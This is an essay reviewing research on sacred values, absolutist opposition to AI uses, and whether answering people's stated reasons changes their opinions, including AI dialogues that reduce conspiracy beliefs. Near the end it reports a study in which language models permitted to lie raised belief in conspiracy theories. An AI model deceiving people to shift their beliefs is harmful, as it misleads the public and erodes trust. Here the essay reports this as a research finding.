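Much of this research put invented situations to American students who had nothing at stake. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed people who had a great deal at stake: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises in question. The researchers classed 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about four in five of the refugees as moral absolutists, meaning that they rejected any trade over the issue however much their people would gain.

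Each participant read a hypothetical peace deal. A random third saw only the painful compromise, another third saw it with a material benefit added, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side. The researchers ran two experiments with each group, and the table gives one set of offers for each.

| Participants | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
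| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no Palestinian refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
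| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to their homes in Israel | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Participants who were not absolutists objected less when the deal included a benefit, as an economist would expect. Absolutists reported more anger and disgust when the deal included a benefit, and more support for violent opposition to it. This also happened in versions that offered a life of peace and prosperity, free of the threat of violence, instead of cash.

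Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Among absolutist students, a concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence to a quarter, although the fall in their average support for violence was less statistically certain. Practical benefits explain little of this. The settlers' deal already stated that Israel would take in no refugees, so nothing changed on the ground when the Palestinians gave up the right of return. The concessions also did not make participants more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully.

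The researchers assigned the offers at random, so differences in how absolutists reacted to each offer must come from the offers themselves. The sacred value is a less certain explanation for why absolutists and other participants reacted differently, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. Absolutists may, for example, distrust the other side more, and a payment from an enemy can look like a bribe or a trick. The deals were also imaginary, and the study measured what people said they felt and supported.

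Later studies have reported the same backfire, but most of those listed in *Religion, group threat and sacred values* come from the same circle of researchers. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025) used a different method. It compared 256 possible deals using representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians, and found 55 that both populations valued above the status quo. The favourites brought practical benefits in daily life, such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases. This suggests that material benefits can still win over a population in which many people hold sacred values. It does not contradict Ginges and colleagues, because a representative sample mixes absolutists with other people, and the favoured deals also included a symbolic element, the recognition of Israel as a nation state for the Jewish people.

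None of these experiments concerned AI, and few people feel about chatbots the way settlers and refugees feel about land. But if the finding carries over, the health service would make matters worse by promising the panel that the savings will pay for a new youth centre. It might do better to state publicly that people in distress deserve a human being and that the chatbot falls short of this. Such a statement could be honest, or it could be a way to calm people down while changing nothing, so less anger would not show that the service had answered the objection.

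### How absolute are these values?

Baron and Leshner doubted that people who say "never" mean it. A person may declare that no benefit could justify destroying a rainforest without having considered a benefit such as a cure for malaria. In their first experiment, an interviewer read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as buying clothes from a manufacturer that uses child labour, and asked whether each could ever be acceptable. In 57% of cases the students said no, however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would make the action acceptable. They could do so for about half of the actions they had ruled out, but changed only about 10% of those answers.

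A later online experiment with 63 people had a larger effect. Some participants looked for counterexamples to half of the items. The share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on those items and hardly changed on the other half. People did not question their other absolute answers unless asked.

The experiments on risk are harder to reconcile with an absolute value. If a loss is infinitely bad, any chance of it is infinitely bad too, because infinity multiplied by one in ten million is still infinity. Yet people who call life priceless accept a small risk of losing their own when they cross a road to collect a cheque. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine being regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Some said that a given version was acceptable only if it did no harm, or was unacceptable even then. These participants still approved it 43% of the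 time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it about 8% of the time.

Participants may have treated a one in ten million chance as zero, which would leave the rule intact. A final experiment therefore varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. People with protected values were more willing to accept one instance of harm than 125, although they usually claim that the amount makes no difference. Participants also faced conflicts between protected values, in which they had to choose which of two protected government programmes to cut. In about two thirds of cases, they saw nothing immoral in cutting either.

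Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That description fits the experiments on risk better than the ones on counterexamples, in which most absolute answers did not change when participants were directly asked to find an exception. The samples were also small and mostly students, and some participants may have come up with exceptions because the researchers asked for them. Ginges and colleagues suspected that people compromise on such values more easily in a laboratory than in a real dispute. But they tested something different, offering people a benefit for giving something up, whereas Baron and Leshner asked people to find their own exceptions. A person could be insulted by the offer and still think of an exception in private.

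The organisers could try this with the counselling participant by asking her about a caller at three in the morning who will otherwise wait six hours for a counsellor. If she would let that caller use the chatbot, her value has a limit. But she would still object to replacing counsellors in ordinary cases, and as Baron and Leshner acknowledge, outweighing a value that has exceptions may still take a very large benefit. The organisers would learn where her limit lies, which is more useful to them than knowing whether she says "never".

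### Why the holder may give practical reasons first

If she held this value all along, she may have begun with privacy because she expected only practical reasons to get a hearing. Scott and colleagues point out that people treat an absolute moral value as an axiom that needs no justification. When an official asks her why a chatbot should not counsel people, she has no deeper reason to offer, and "because it's wrong" sounds like a refusal to take part. The officials have come to talk about data and accuracy, so she looks for an objection of that kind that supports the same verdict. She can find one quickly because new technology usually has faults. When the organisers answer it, she finds another. She says what she believed at the start only when she has run out of other objections or feels that people are listening.

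This explanation is only a proposal, because none of the experiments above varied what participants thought their listeners would accept. Tetlock's question about organ markets comes nearest. Most people kept their verdict after he removed their practical objections, but he did not show that they had chosen those objections to suit their audience. The best support comes from Royzman's interviews, in which students dropped reasons they still believed because they thought the rules of the exercise required it. People who do that may also offer reasons because they expect their listeners to accept them.

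Wishful thinking could produce the same series of reasons, even in someone who gives no thought to an audience. Someone who believes that machines must not comfort the distressed has a reason to want the machines to be bad at it, because then nobody would lose anything from a ban. Baron and Leshner found slight evidence of such thinking when participants said that hard choices "can always be avoided" in 23% of conflicts between protected values, compared with 12% of conflicts between ordinary ones. If this explanation is right, the participant sincerely believed that the transcripts would leak and the advice would be poor, and her value made both beliefs attractive to her.

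Some evidence also suggests that people don't keep sacred values to themselves. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* argues that these values appeal to people partly because they supply a ready justification and remove the need to weigh anything up. Baron and Leshner's participants readily answered "never" when the questionnaire offered that option, and people responding to environmental surveys wrote it in the margins unprompted. If people who hold sacred values do stay silent at a public meeting, the format may be the cause. The convenience of sacred values also suggests a less flattering explanation for the participant's third reason. A person who has lost two practical arguments may turn to a sacred value because no trial can refute it, even if she had not thought of the matter as sacred before.

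An experiment could separate some of these possibilities. Before anyone speaks, researchers could tell half of a group that the panel will give moral objections as much weight as practical ones, and tell the other half nothing. If people choose practical reasons to suit the audience, the first half should state the moral objection sooner and change reasons less often. If the practical reasons come from wishful thinking, the announcement should make little difference, because people would still believe the chatbot leaks. Researchers could also ask everyone privately, before the discussion, whether any benefit could make the chatbot acceptable. The answers would help identify those who treated the matter as sacred only after their other arguments had failed.

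## How much opposition to AI would survive if its stated reasons were answered?

Surveys suggest that much of the opposition to AI would disappear if AI did the work better than people, but that some would remain, especially to its use in caregiving. Researchers can't reliably estimate how much would remain because the results depend so much on how they ask. Most opponents in one group of surveys said that no benefit would change their minds, while nearly everyone in another survey could name something that would.

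### Opponents who say that nothing would change their minds

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Inzlicht and colleagues, began in 2025 as two surveys and grew to four studies. The first of the four measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. It found that headlines about AI used about as much moral language as those about genetically modified food and vaccines, with surges after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. So newspapers treat AI as a moral subject, but their headlines don't show why any particular reader objects to it.

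The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal work and companionship. Between 6% and 44% opposed each use. Most of these opponents gave the answers that Baron and Spranca's theory predicts for a protected value. They were consequence-insensitive, meaning they wanted a ban whatever the risks and benefits. They also said the amount made no difference and the practice would be wrong everywhere.

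Even when most opponents of an AI use oppose it absolutely, meaning regardless of its risks and benefits, they can be a small part of the public. If 6% of people oppose a use, no more than 6% can oppose it absolutely. If 44% oppose it and more than half of them do so absolutely, absolute opponents make up between 22% and 44% of the public. A random sample of 100 residents could therefore include four absolute opponents or forty, depending on the use. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in only three of the four uses it covered.

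People with moral objections typically gave practical reasons when they explained themselves. This finding comes closest to Inzlicht's story about the colleague, and it fits his view that practical language covers a gut feeling. But a person can believe both that AI art should be illegal whatever its benefits and that it will ruin illustrators. If a survey asks why she objects, she may well write about the illustrators. Practical language is also hard to separate from moral language. Someone who complains that AI companies took artists' work without paying for it is describing both a financial loss and an injustice.

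The fourth study measured behaviour. The researchers gave earlier participants a grading task 75 and 573 days after their surveys, and using AI for it would have benefited them. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that people who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less. This is better evidence than another questionnaire because participants who declined to use AI gave up a benefit, and because the attitude still predicted behaviour more than a year later.

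The participants' reasons are less clear. The researchers knew that AI would help with the task, but participants who thought AI unreliable might have doubted that. A belief that AI makes mistakes could also last 573 days and keep people from using it. The task also measured what people chose for themselves, so it has little bearing on whether they would let others use AI.

The early version of the paper took its results to support the idea that moral attitudes to AI come first and shape later rationalisations. The latest version is more cautious about cause and effect, and concludes only that resistance is partly moral. The change is sensible, since a survey that records a verdict and its reasons in one sitting cannot establish which came first.

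### One attitude to AI, or many separate judgements?

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues' main argument against the practical reasons is statistical. They used structural equation modelling, which looks for unobserved variables, called latent factors, behind the correlations among people's answers. A single factor explained the answers best, and people who moralised one use of AI tended to moralise the others. The researchers interpret this factor as a general moral sentiment about AI. If people judged each use by its own risks and benefits, their attitudes to AI art might have little connection with their attitudes to legal AI.

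A general belief would produce this result just as a general sentiment would. A person who thinks that AI systems make things up has a practical reason to object to AI lawyers, AI doctors and AI news. So does a person who distrusts the few companies that build most of these systems. Some people also agree more readily than others with strongly worded statements, whatever the subject. The single factor is evidence against the idea that each objection depends only on facts about one application, but it is consistent with people having practical reasons that apply to AI in general.

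People object to some uses of AI much more than others. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each person rated 12 of them on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons averaged 1.31, while thanking an AI assistant averaged 6.01. Differences between applications accounted for about 37% of the variation in ratings.

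The two findings are compatible because one concerns differences between people and the other concerns differences between applications. Suppose two residents each rate ten uses of AI. Both rate computer support near the top and school teaching near the bottom, but one rates every use two points lower than the other does. Her general dislike of AI would show up as a single factor, and their shared ranking of the uses would show up in the averages.

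Eriksson and colleagues also tested what separates acceptable applications from unacceptable ones. For each application, participants ticked any of five descriptions that applied: it is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. The researchers then predicted each application's average acceptability from the share of participants who ticked each description, using a model fitted to the other 99 applications. The five descriptions explained 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, while risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%.

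The gap between those two figures matters for how much an answer could achieve. Developers can reduce risks and increase benefits by improving a system, but making an AI companion more reliable will hardly persuade people who object to it because they find it unnatural. For applications run by organisations, unnaturalness and dishonesty had the strongest associations with low acceptability, while perceived benefit had no statistically significant association. For personal uses, perceived benefit had the strongest association of the five factors. Evidence of benefit may therefore be less effective at answering objections to a health service's chatbot than objections to a nutrition app.

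However, people may tick "risky" because they already disapprove, the same problem that affected the studies of abortion and incest. For each application, Eriksson and colleagues therefore averaged the ticks of people who accepted it and people who rejected it, so that disapproval alone could not raise the score. The five descriptions then explained 46.6% of the variation, about half the original figure. People on opposite sides tended to see the same applications as risky (a correlation of 0.69) but barely agreed about which were beneficial (0.20). Beliefs about benefit seem to depend more on whether people accept the application than beliefs about risk do, so listing benefits may not win opponents over.

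### What happens when people imagine a better AI

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tested the effect of AI's performance more directly in *Performance or Principle* (2025). They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each participant rated ten occupations twice, first assuming AI had its current abilities, then assuming it outperformed people in the job's core tasks at a much lower cost. Majorities supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the better AI. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* concludes from this that most resistance depends on what people think AI can do.

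These percentages count occupations, not people. An occupation is added to the total if support for automating it rises from 48% to 52%, but not if it rises from 5% to 45%. So the survey does not imply that 28% of Americans changed their minds, and the share who did could be higher or lower. Each occupation had only about 25 ratings, so the result for any single one is quite uncertain. Random error could put many occupations on the wrong side of 50%, but it is unlikely to have produced the whole rise.

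About 12% of the occupations stayed off limits however well AI performed. The institute lists clergy, childcare workers and therapists among them. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* adds artists, athletes and funeral directors, and suggests that in such work it matters who does the job as well as how it turns out. The counselling participant would recognise this argument. The trial the organisers showed her was a real version of Friis and Riley's second question, about work that many Americans want to reserve for people even if AI does it better.

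Friis and Riley identified these occupations with a seven-item scale of moral repugnance. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) quotes one item: "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." Friis and Riley averaged each occupation's scores on a scale from 1 to 7 and called automation of the job repugnant if the average was reliably above the midpoint of 4. An average above 4 means that people lean towards rejecting automation, though a fair number may still accept it, so the institute overstates the result when it describes such jobs as facing "complete rejection".

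The division between performance and principle also leaves out many occupations. Even with the better AI, about 42% of occupations lacked majority support for automation, but only 12% counted as off limits, so at least 30% of all occupations fell into neither group. People may have objected to automating these jobs for practical reasons unrelated to how well AI works, most obviously unemployment. An AI that does the job better and much more cheaply removes the objection that AI makes mistakes, but it strengthens the objection about lost jobs. A person who still says no may therefore have a practical objection that hasn't been answered.

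People are much more relaxed about AI that helps a worker without replacing them, with support of 94% to 96% reported in the Poznań commentary. Questions about whole occupations can also hide distinctions within a job. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to generative AI, and found that many would use it for one task but not for a similar one. One academic used it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "That wouldn't be my contribution". If a survey asked her whether AI should do a lecturer's work, neither yes nor no would describe her view well.

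### Asking people what would change their minds

In the survey described in the first section, Mun and colleagues let participants name the condition themselves. Each person judged five possible AI systems, which produced 985 answers. In the published version of the study, *Why (Not) Use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025), 53% of the answers mentioned how well the system worked, 40% how people would use it and 36% its effects on society, and an answer could mention more than one. For systems that would replace workers, answers mentioned effects on society most often, at 45%, which supports the suspicion that Friis and Riley's second scenario left an important objection unanswered.

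Some of the conditions would be easy to meet. One participant could accept an AI that interviews applicants for government benefits if it only read and screened applications and made no decisions. Other people objected on principle. One wrote that it is immoral to have an AI "try and sell you things". People used this rule-based reasoning most often about the AI school teacher, in 30% of cases, and tended to be more confident in their verdicts when they did.

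Only 7% of the answers were classed as naming no condition, for example because the person said they would not change their mind. This looks very different from the finding that most opponents of AI are consequence-insensitive. Mun and colleagues counted supporters as well as opponents, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But their published averages imply that about 284 of the 985 verdicts were against developing the system. Even if all the unconditional answers came from opponents, they would make up only about a quarter of those verdicts.

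The difference most likely comes from the form of the question. Mun and colleagues' unfinished sentence nudges people towards naming a condition. A statement that something is wrong whatever its benefits nudges them away from doing so, because it lets them express strong feelings and agreeing with it takes less effort than thinking of an exception. Baron and Leshner saw a mild form of this effect when students changed some of their absolute answers after looking for counterexamples. The first format probably undercounts people who would never accept a use of AI, and the second probably overcounts them.

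The conditions people name can also be poor guides to what they would do. One supporter of an AI lifestyle coach said that it might improve some people's health but that they would oppose it if "it caused harm to even one person". Taken literally, that condition would rule out nearly every health product in use. The participant probably meant that harm matters a great deal. An opponent who says that an AI teacher would be fine if it helped disadvantaged children may be speaking just as loosely.

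Even the count of unconditional answers is unreliable. A language model sorted the written answers into categories, and Mun and colleagues used a different model in an earlier version of the study. That model assigned 42% of the answers to effects on society and 32% to conditions about use, reversing the order of the two categories. The earlier version gives the share of unconditional answers as 0.02%, which would be less than one answer out of 985 and is presumably a misprint for 2%. If so, the share more than tripled between versions even though the answers were the same. When an organisation uses a language model to summarise public comments, its results could easily vary with the choice of model in the same way without anyone noticing.

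### A question borrowed from genetically modified food

The measures of moral opposition that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues used were used earlier in research on genetically modified food, and Yoel Inbar, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has worked on both subjects. Respondents to the food surveys read a short description of genetic engineering and say whether they agree with a few statements. One is "I do not oppose this." Another is that the practice "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks" (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*). Researchers classify opponents who agree with the second statement as absolutists or, in later work, as consequence-insensitive.

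Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, found that 64% of a sample resembling the American public opposed genetic modification, and that 71% of these opponents, or 45% of everyone surveyed, were absolutists. They concluded that evidence and arguments about risks and benefits will not influence many opponents. Critics have attacked both the measure of absolutism and this conclusion, but if both carry over to AI, there is little point in answering many people's reasons.

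The philosopher Daniel Hicks objected to the conclusion because ignoring risks and benefits is not the same as ignoring evidence. Suppose an illustrator thinks that nobody should sell an image generator trained on artists' work without their consent. She agrees that such a product should be illegal whatever its benefits to the public. But she would withdraw her objection to a particular product if its maker showed her that every artist had agreed. A survey that classed her as impossible to persuade would be wrong, because her view of a product depends on evidence about consent rather than evidence about risks and benefits.

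Another dispute concerned harm. Scott and colleagues found that disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after controlling for people's assessments of risk and benefit. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein replied in *No Absolutism Here* (2016) that perceived harm explained 30 times as much variation in absolutists' moral judgements as disgust did. Scott and colleagues answered that people can think a practice is harmful and also think it should be prohibited no matter what, as most people do about child prostitution. That answer seems right, but neither it nor a correlation between perceived harm and condemnation can show whether opponents of genetically modified food would still oppose it if they came to believe it was harmless.

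In *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* (2020), Royzman and colleagues challenged the survey question used to identify absolutists. Across five studies, most supposed absolutists either did not understand the question or could not give a valid answer to it. When the researchers clarified the question and excluded people who could not validly answer it, absolutism fell to nearly zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which the food was safe and useful, a majority were willing to welcome it in that world.

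The question could produce misleading answers because it requires a person who is convinced that modified food is dangerous to suppose that the danger is minor and say what she would think then. She may overlook the supposition or be unable to take it seriously. If she simply wants to record how strongly she objects, she is likely to choose the most emphatic statement on the page.

Even so, "nearly zero" leaves out people who cannot imagine safe modified food. That is reasonable when counting absolutists, because these people haven't said whether they would reject such food if it were safe. But a health service cannot leave them out of its public. One resident might refuse even a perfectly private chatbot, while another doesn't believe a chatbot can be private. Both will go on objecting after the organisers explain the encryption. The first objects whether or not the chatbot is private, but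 somebody the second trusts might be able to settle her doubt. It is more useful for the organisers to tell these two people apart than to know how many true absolutists there are.

Inbar and Waldhof reported in 2022 that people's answers to questions of this kind are flexible, and that some supporters are also insensitive to consequences. A person who would allow a technology whatever its risks is as closed to argument as one who would ban it whatever its benefits. The finding about supporters is useful for research on AI, because surveys that ask only opponents will make closed-mindedness look peculiar to them.

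Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) used the item again in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, with nationally representative samples totaling 1,599 people. They found that 81% of opponents in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France were consequence-insensitive. Compared with other opponents, these people considered the issue more personally important, were less willing to eat the food and were more willing to campaign against it. Confused or careless answers would not correlate so consistently with other attitudes. Inbar and colleagues also describe the attitude more carefully than the 2016 paper did, writing that people "profess" to be insensitive to consequences.

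That wording fits what the item can establish. People who agree with it object firmly and care about the subject, and many of them probably do hold a rule that benefits cannot outweigh. But people whose strong objection is based entirely on fear of harm would also avoid the food and support campaigns against it. So an organiser cannot use the item to predict how a given person would respond if the harm went away. The same doubt applies to the finding that most opponents of AI are consequence-insensitive, and to the statement in Friis and Riley's scale that a job should stay off limits however advanced AI becomes.

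*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition with statements such as one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The paper acknowledges that these statements are less suited to testing objections that depend on outcomes. Testing those would require a survey to vary the weapons' expected performance, their legality, the harm to civilians or the strategic consequences. Friis and Riley did something like this for performance and cost, but they changed both together and left participants to imagine everything else.

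### Nobody in these surveys received an answer

No researchers in the AI surveys described here asked people for their reasons, answered those reasons, and then asked again. Friis and Riley came closest, since they had the same people rate each occupation twice. But they measured support for automation without first asking for each person's reason and answering it. Everyone imagined the same improvement, including people who had never doubted that AI could do the job. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues returned to the same people months later, but to see whether they would use AI. Mun and colleagues collected a reason and a condition from each person in a single session, and Eriksson and colleagues also collected all their ratings in one session.

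The surveys can therefore measure how many people object to a use of AI, which uses they find worst and what they expect would change their minds, but not how often people switch objections as Inzlicht's colleague did. Unless a researcher is there for both conversations, someone who drops a privacy objection and takes up one about accuracy looks the same as someone who held both from the beginning. Repeating a survey with new participants would not help. If 30% of people cited privacy in each of two years, the figure would look stable even if quite different people held that objection each year.

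Imagined answers may also be more persuasive than real ones. A participant who accepts the premise that an AI outperforms people doesn't have to ask who measured its performance or who paid for the study, but the counselling participant would have to ask both about a real chatbot. She might say in a survey that she could accept a chatbot whose records never leak, then reject a real one because the only evidence of its privacy comes from the people who want to install it. Surveys could also underestimate acceptance. Someone who says she would never accept an AI counsellor has usually not encountered one, and might soften after a friend used it on a bad night. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of an application generally accepted it more, but they could not tell how much of this was because experience changed people's minds and how much was because people who already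 approved were more likely to try it.

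## What happens to an opinion when its stated reason is answered?

When researchers correct a factual belief, people usually accept at least part of the correction, but the opinion that seemed to rest on the belief often barely changes. Opinions change more when they are claims about facts, and when the answer addresses the reasons the person gave.

The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers correct a belief for a random group of participants, then compare that group's opinions with the other participants'. The AI surveys did not do this. Most of the experiments concern politicians, immigration or conspiracy theories, so they are only an indirect guide to objections to AI.

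### Corrections that changed beliefs but not verdicts

In an experiment during the 2016 US presidential campaign, fact-checking Donald Trump changed what his supporters believed about crime but did not measurably change their opinion of him (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019, *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*). About 4,200 people took part in the experiment, the first of two in the paper. Some read a news story about Trump's warnings of rising crime, and others read the same story with FBI figures showing a long fall in crime. In one of the two samples, Trump supporters who read the plain story rated the change in crime at 4.17 on a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant a bigger increase. Those who saw the figures rated it at 3.31. The rating was still only about 3.6 when the story also quoted Trump's campaign chairman dismissing the figures.

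The second experiment, run on the night of a presidential debate, corrected Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. His supporters again revised their beliefs. Five days later they were slightly less likely to say he had won the debate, but just as likely to vote for him. Coppock (2023) summarises the wider research similarly, saying that the effect of a fact-check on beliefs fades but remains detectable, while its effect on attitudes to the politician is "minuscule at best".

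A small effect on attitudes could still have gone undetected. In the first experiment, the fact-check lowered supporters' ratings of Trump by 0.10 points in one sample and 0.21 in the other, on a five-point scale. Both margins of error include no change, but also a fall of more than a third of a point. The fact-check also only partly corrected supporters' beliefs about crime, since the average supporter still placed it slightly above the middle of the scale.

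Researchers disagree about whether a partial correction counts as a success. Chan and Albarracín pooled 75 studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science fail on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues disputed this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). In a 2026 reply, Chan and Albarracín explained that by debunking they meant showing a misconception to be false, not just reducing belief in it. By that standard, many of the reasons experimenters tried to answer remain partly unanswered.

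A bigger problem is that none of the Trump supporters had said they supported him because crime was rising. The researchers corrected Trump's claim, which may not have been anyone's reason for supporting him. Supporters who saw the FBI figures also rated federal crime statistics as less accurate, even though their own beliefs moved closer to the figures. The counselling participant might likewise worry less about leaks but trust the health service less for having reassured her.

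Research on immigration shows the same gap between a belief and a reason. Americans in one study thought that 28% of the population was born abroad, when the true figure was 12%. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, gave people the true figure in seven survey experiments over 11 years. In one experiment, explicit correction lowered people's estimates by 11 percentage points, but across the series attitudes to immigration did not consistently change. A single experiment could mislead, because the results sometimes conflicted. In the 2016 version of the paper, a correction in 2006 made people's views more restrictive, while similar information in 2008 made them less restrictive. Two parallel surveys in 2010 did not resolve the difference.

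John Sides suggested in Good Authority that people may form their attitudes to immigrants for other reasons and then produce estimates that fit. Correcting the estimates would then be like correcting the colleague's figures on AI's water use if the colleague had looked them up only to defend a dislike of AI.

Other facts about immigrants have had more effect. Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020), in *Does information change attitudes towards immigrants?*, corrected beliefs about what immigrants are like as well as how many there are. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (2020) reports that this reduced negative attitudes for at least a month. People may care more about whether immigrants find work and learn the language than about how many there are. So a correction can fail because it addresses a fact that never mattered much to people,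 even if they would respond to a different one.

### Do people replace the reason they lost?

In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) looked directly for replacement reasons in an experiment, analysing answers from 962 Americans surveyed in January 2022. Participants learned that 8.6% of white Americans received food stamps, then estimated the share among Mexican immigrants. The researchers told a random group the true figure, about 15%. People who had guessed too high lowered their estimates, but their support for more immigration did not detectably change.

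Rovelo and colleagues expected that people might protect their attitude by switching from an economic worry to a cultural one, which would be a clear case of shifting justification. But people who received the correction expressed about as much concern over immigration's cultural impact as people who did not.

The researchers also checked whether people changed their standard after being corrected, by lowering the share of immigrants they thought should be allowed food stamps. Among everyone who had guessed too high, the correction lowered this share by 2.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Among those who had guessed furthest above the truth, the share was about 34% with the correction and 43% without it. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers had not planned to analyse this group separately and call the result exploratory.

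Even that gap may not reflect motivated reasoning. People who have just read the figure 15% may give a lower answer to whatever percentage question comes next, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The experiment had no unrelated percentage question to rule this out. Rovelo and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a correction reduced economic worries about migrants but left overall attitudes unchanged. They treat it as some support for switching, but people who had several reasons from the start would produce the same result.

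There is surprisingly little direct evidence that people invent a new reason after a correction. They may do this mainly in conversation, when someone is waiting for a reply. A survey participant whose reason has been answered can tick the same box as before without giving a new one.

### Answering the reasons people give themselves

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then discussed that evidence with them over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

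In 2026, *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which describes inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the paper's public dataset. Costello and colleagues released a corrected data record that September. It covers 2,044 believers, and the main results still hold. Nyhan, whose own fact-checks had failed to change opinions of Trump, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments.

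In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then ran two experiments with 2,193 people to find out why the dialogues work. The first changed one feature of the procedure at a time. In the second, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with a fall of 1.4 points in the control group.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
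|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| The AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI gives much shorter replies | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants are told the exchange is a debate | 11.9 |
| The statement participants rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| The AI tries to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than half the standard effect, so some of the other features may matter a little.

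The version that left out participants' own evidence is the most relevant to shifting reasons. Normally, participants rated a summary that could include the evidence they had cited. Someone who believed the moon landing was faked because the flag appeared to wave might have given up the point about the flag and rated the summary lower, while still believing the landing was faked. If this explained the results, the effect should have shrunk when the summary left out the flag. It did not, so people were becoming less sure of the conclusion, not just of one argument for it.

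Most participants still did not change sides. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The rest often lost some confidence, but many of them would have given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. An organiser who asks only whether a participant still objects could miss the same kind of change.

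Later work extends the method to other beliefs. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Shaye-Ann Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans in which the dialogues reduced belief in election fraud claims. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that the dialogues also work on conspiracy theories that are still emerging. This is encouraging because many people's beliefs about AI are fairly new.

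These dialogues differ from the fact-checks of Trump in two ways. They answered reasons that participants themselves had given, and they dealt with whether something happened, which evidence can settle. Support for a candidate depends partly on what a voter wants, so a voter can accept every correction and reasonably stay loyal. Because the dialogues and the fact-checks differ in both ways, comparing them cannot show which difference matters more.

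Changing a belief can also change an attitude that depends heavily enough on it. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used the same kind of dialogue in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. According to ADL, the anti-hate organisation that supported the study, the dialogues produced a lasting reduction in antisemitic conspiracy beliefs and made participants more favourable towards Jews.

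However, a false answer can also change someone's mind. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote conspiracies. If the health service used a chatbot to answer residents' objections, it would need to check the chatbot's claims as well as count how many residents changed their minds.

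### Replying to a moral objection with a moral argument

If someone objects on moral grounds, a moral argument might work better than a factual one. The most direct evidence comes from a 2019 conference talk on genetically engineered food by Inbar and colleagues, who tried four replies on absolutist opponents. If the labels and figures on their slide are in the same order, 9% changed their minds after a reply about playing God, 18% after one about naturalness, 15% after one about safety, and 31% after a "moral counter". This pairing is probable but not certain, and it fits the talk's title, in which opposition "responds specifically to moral countering".

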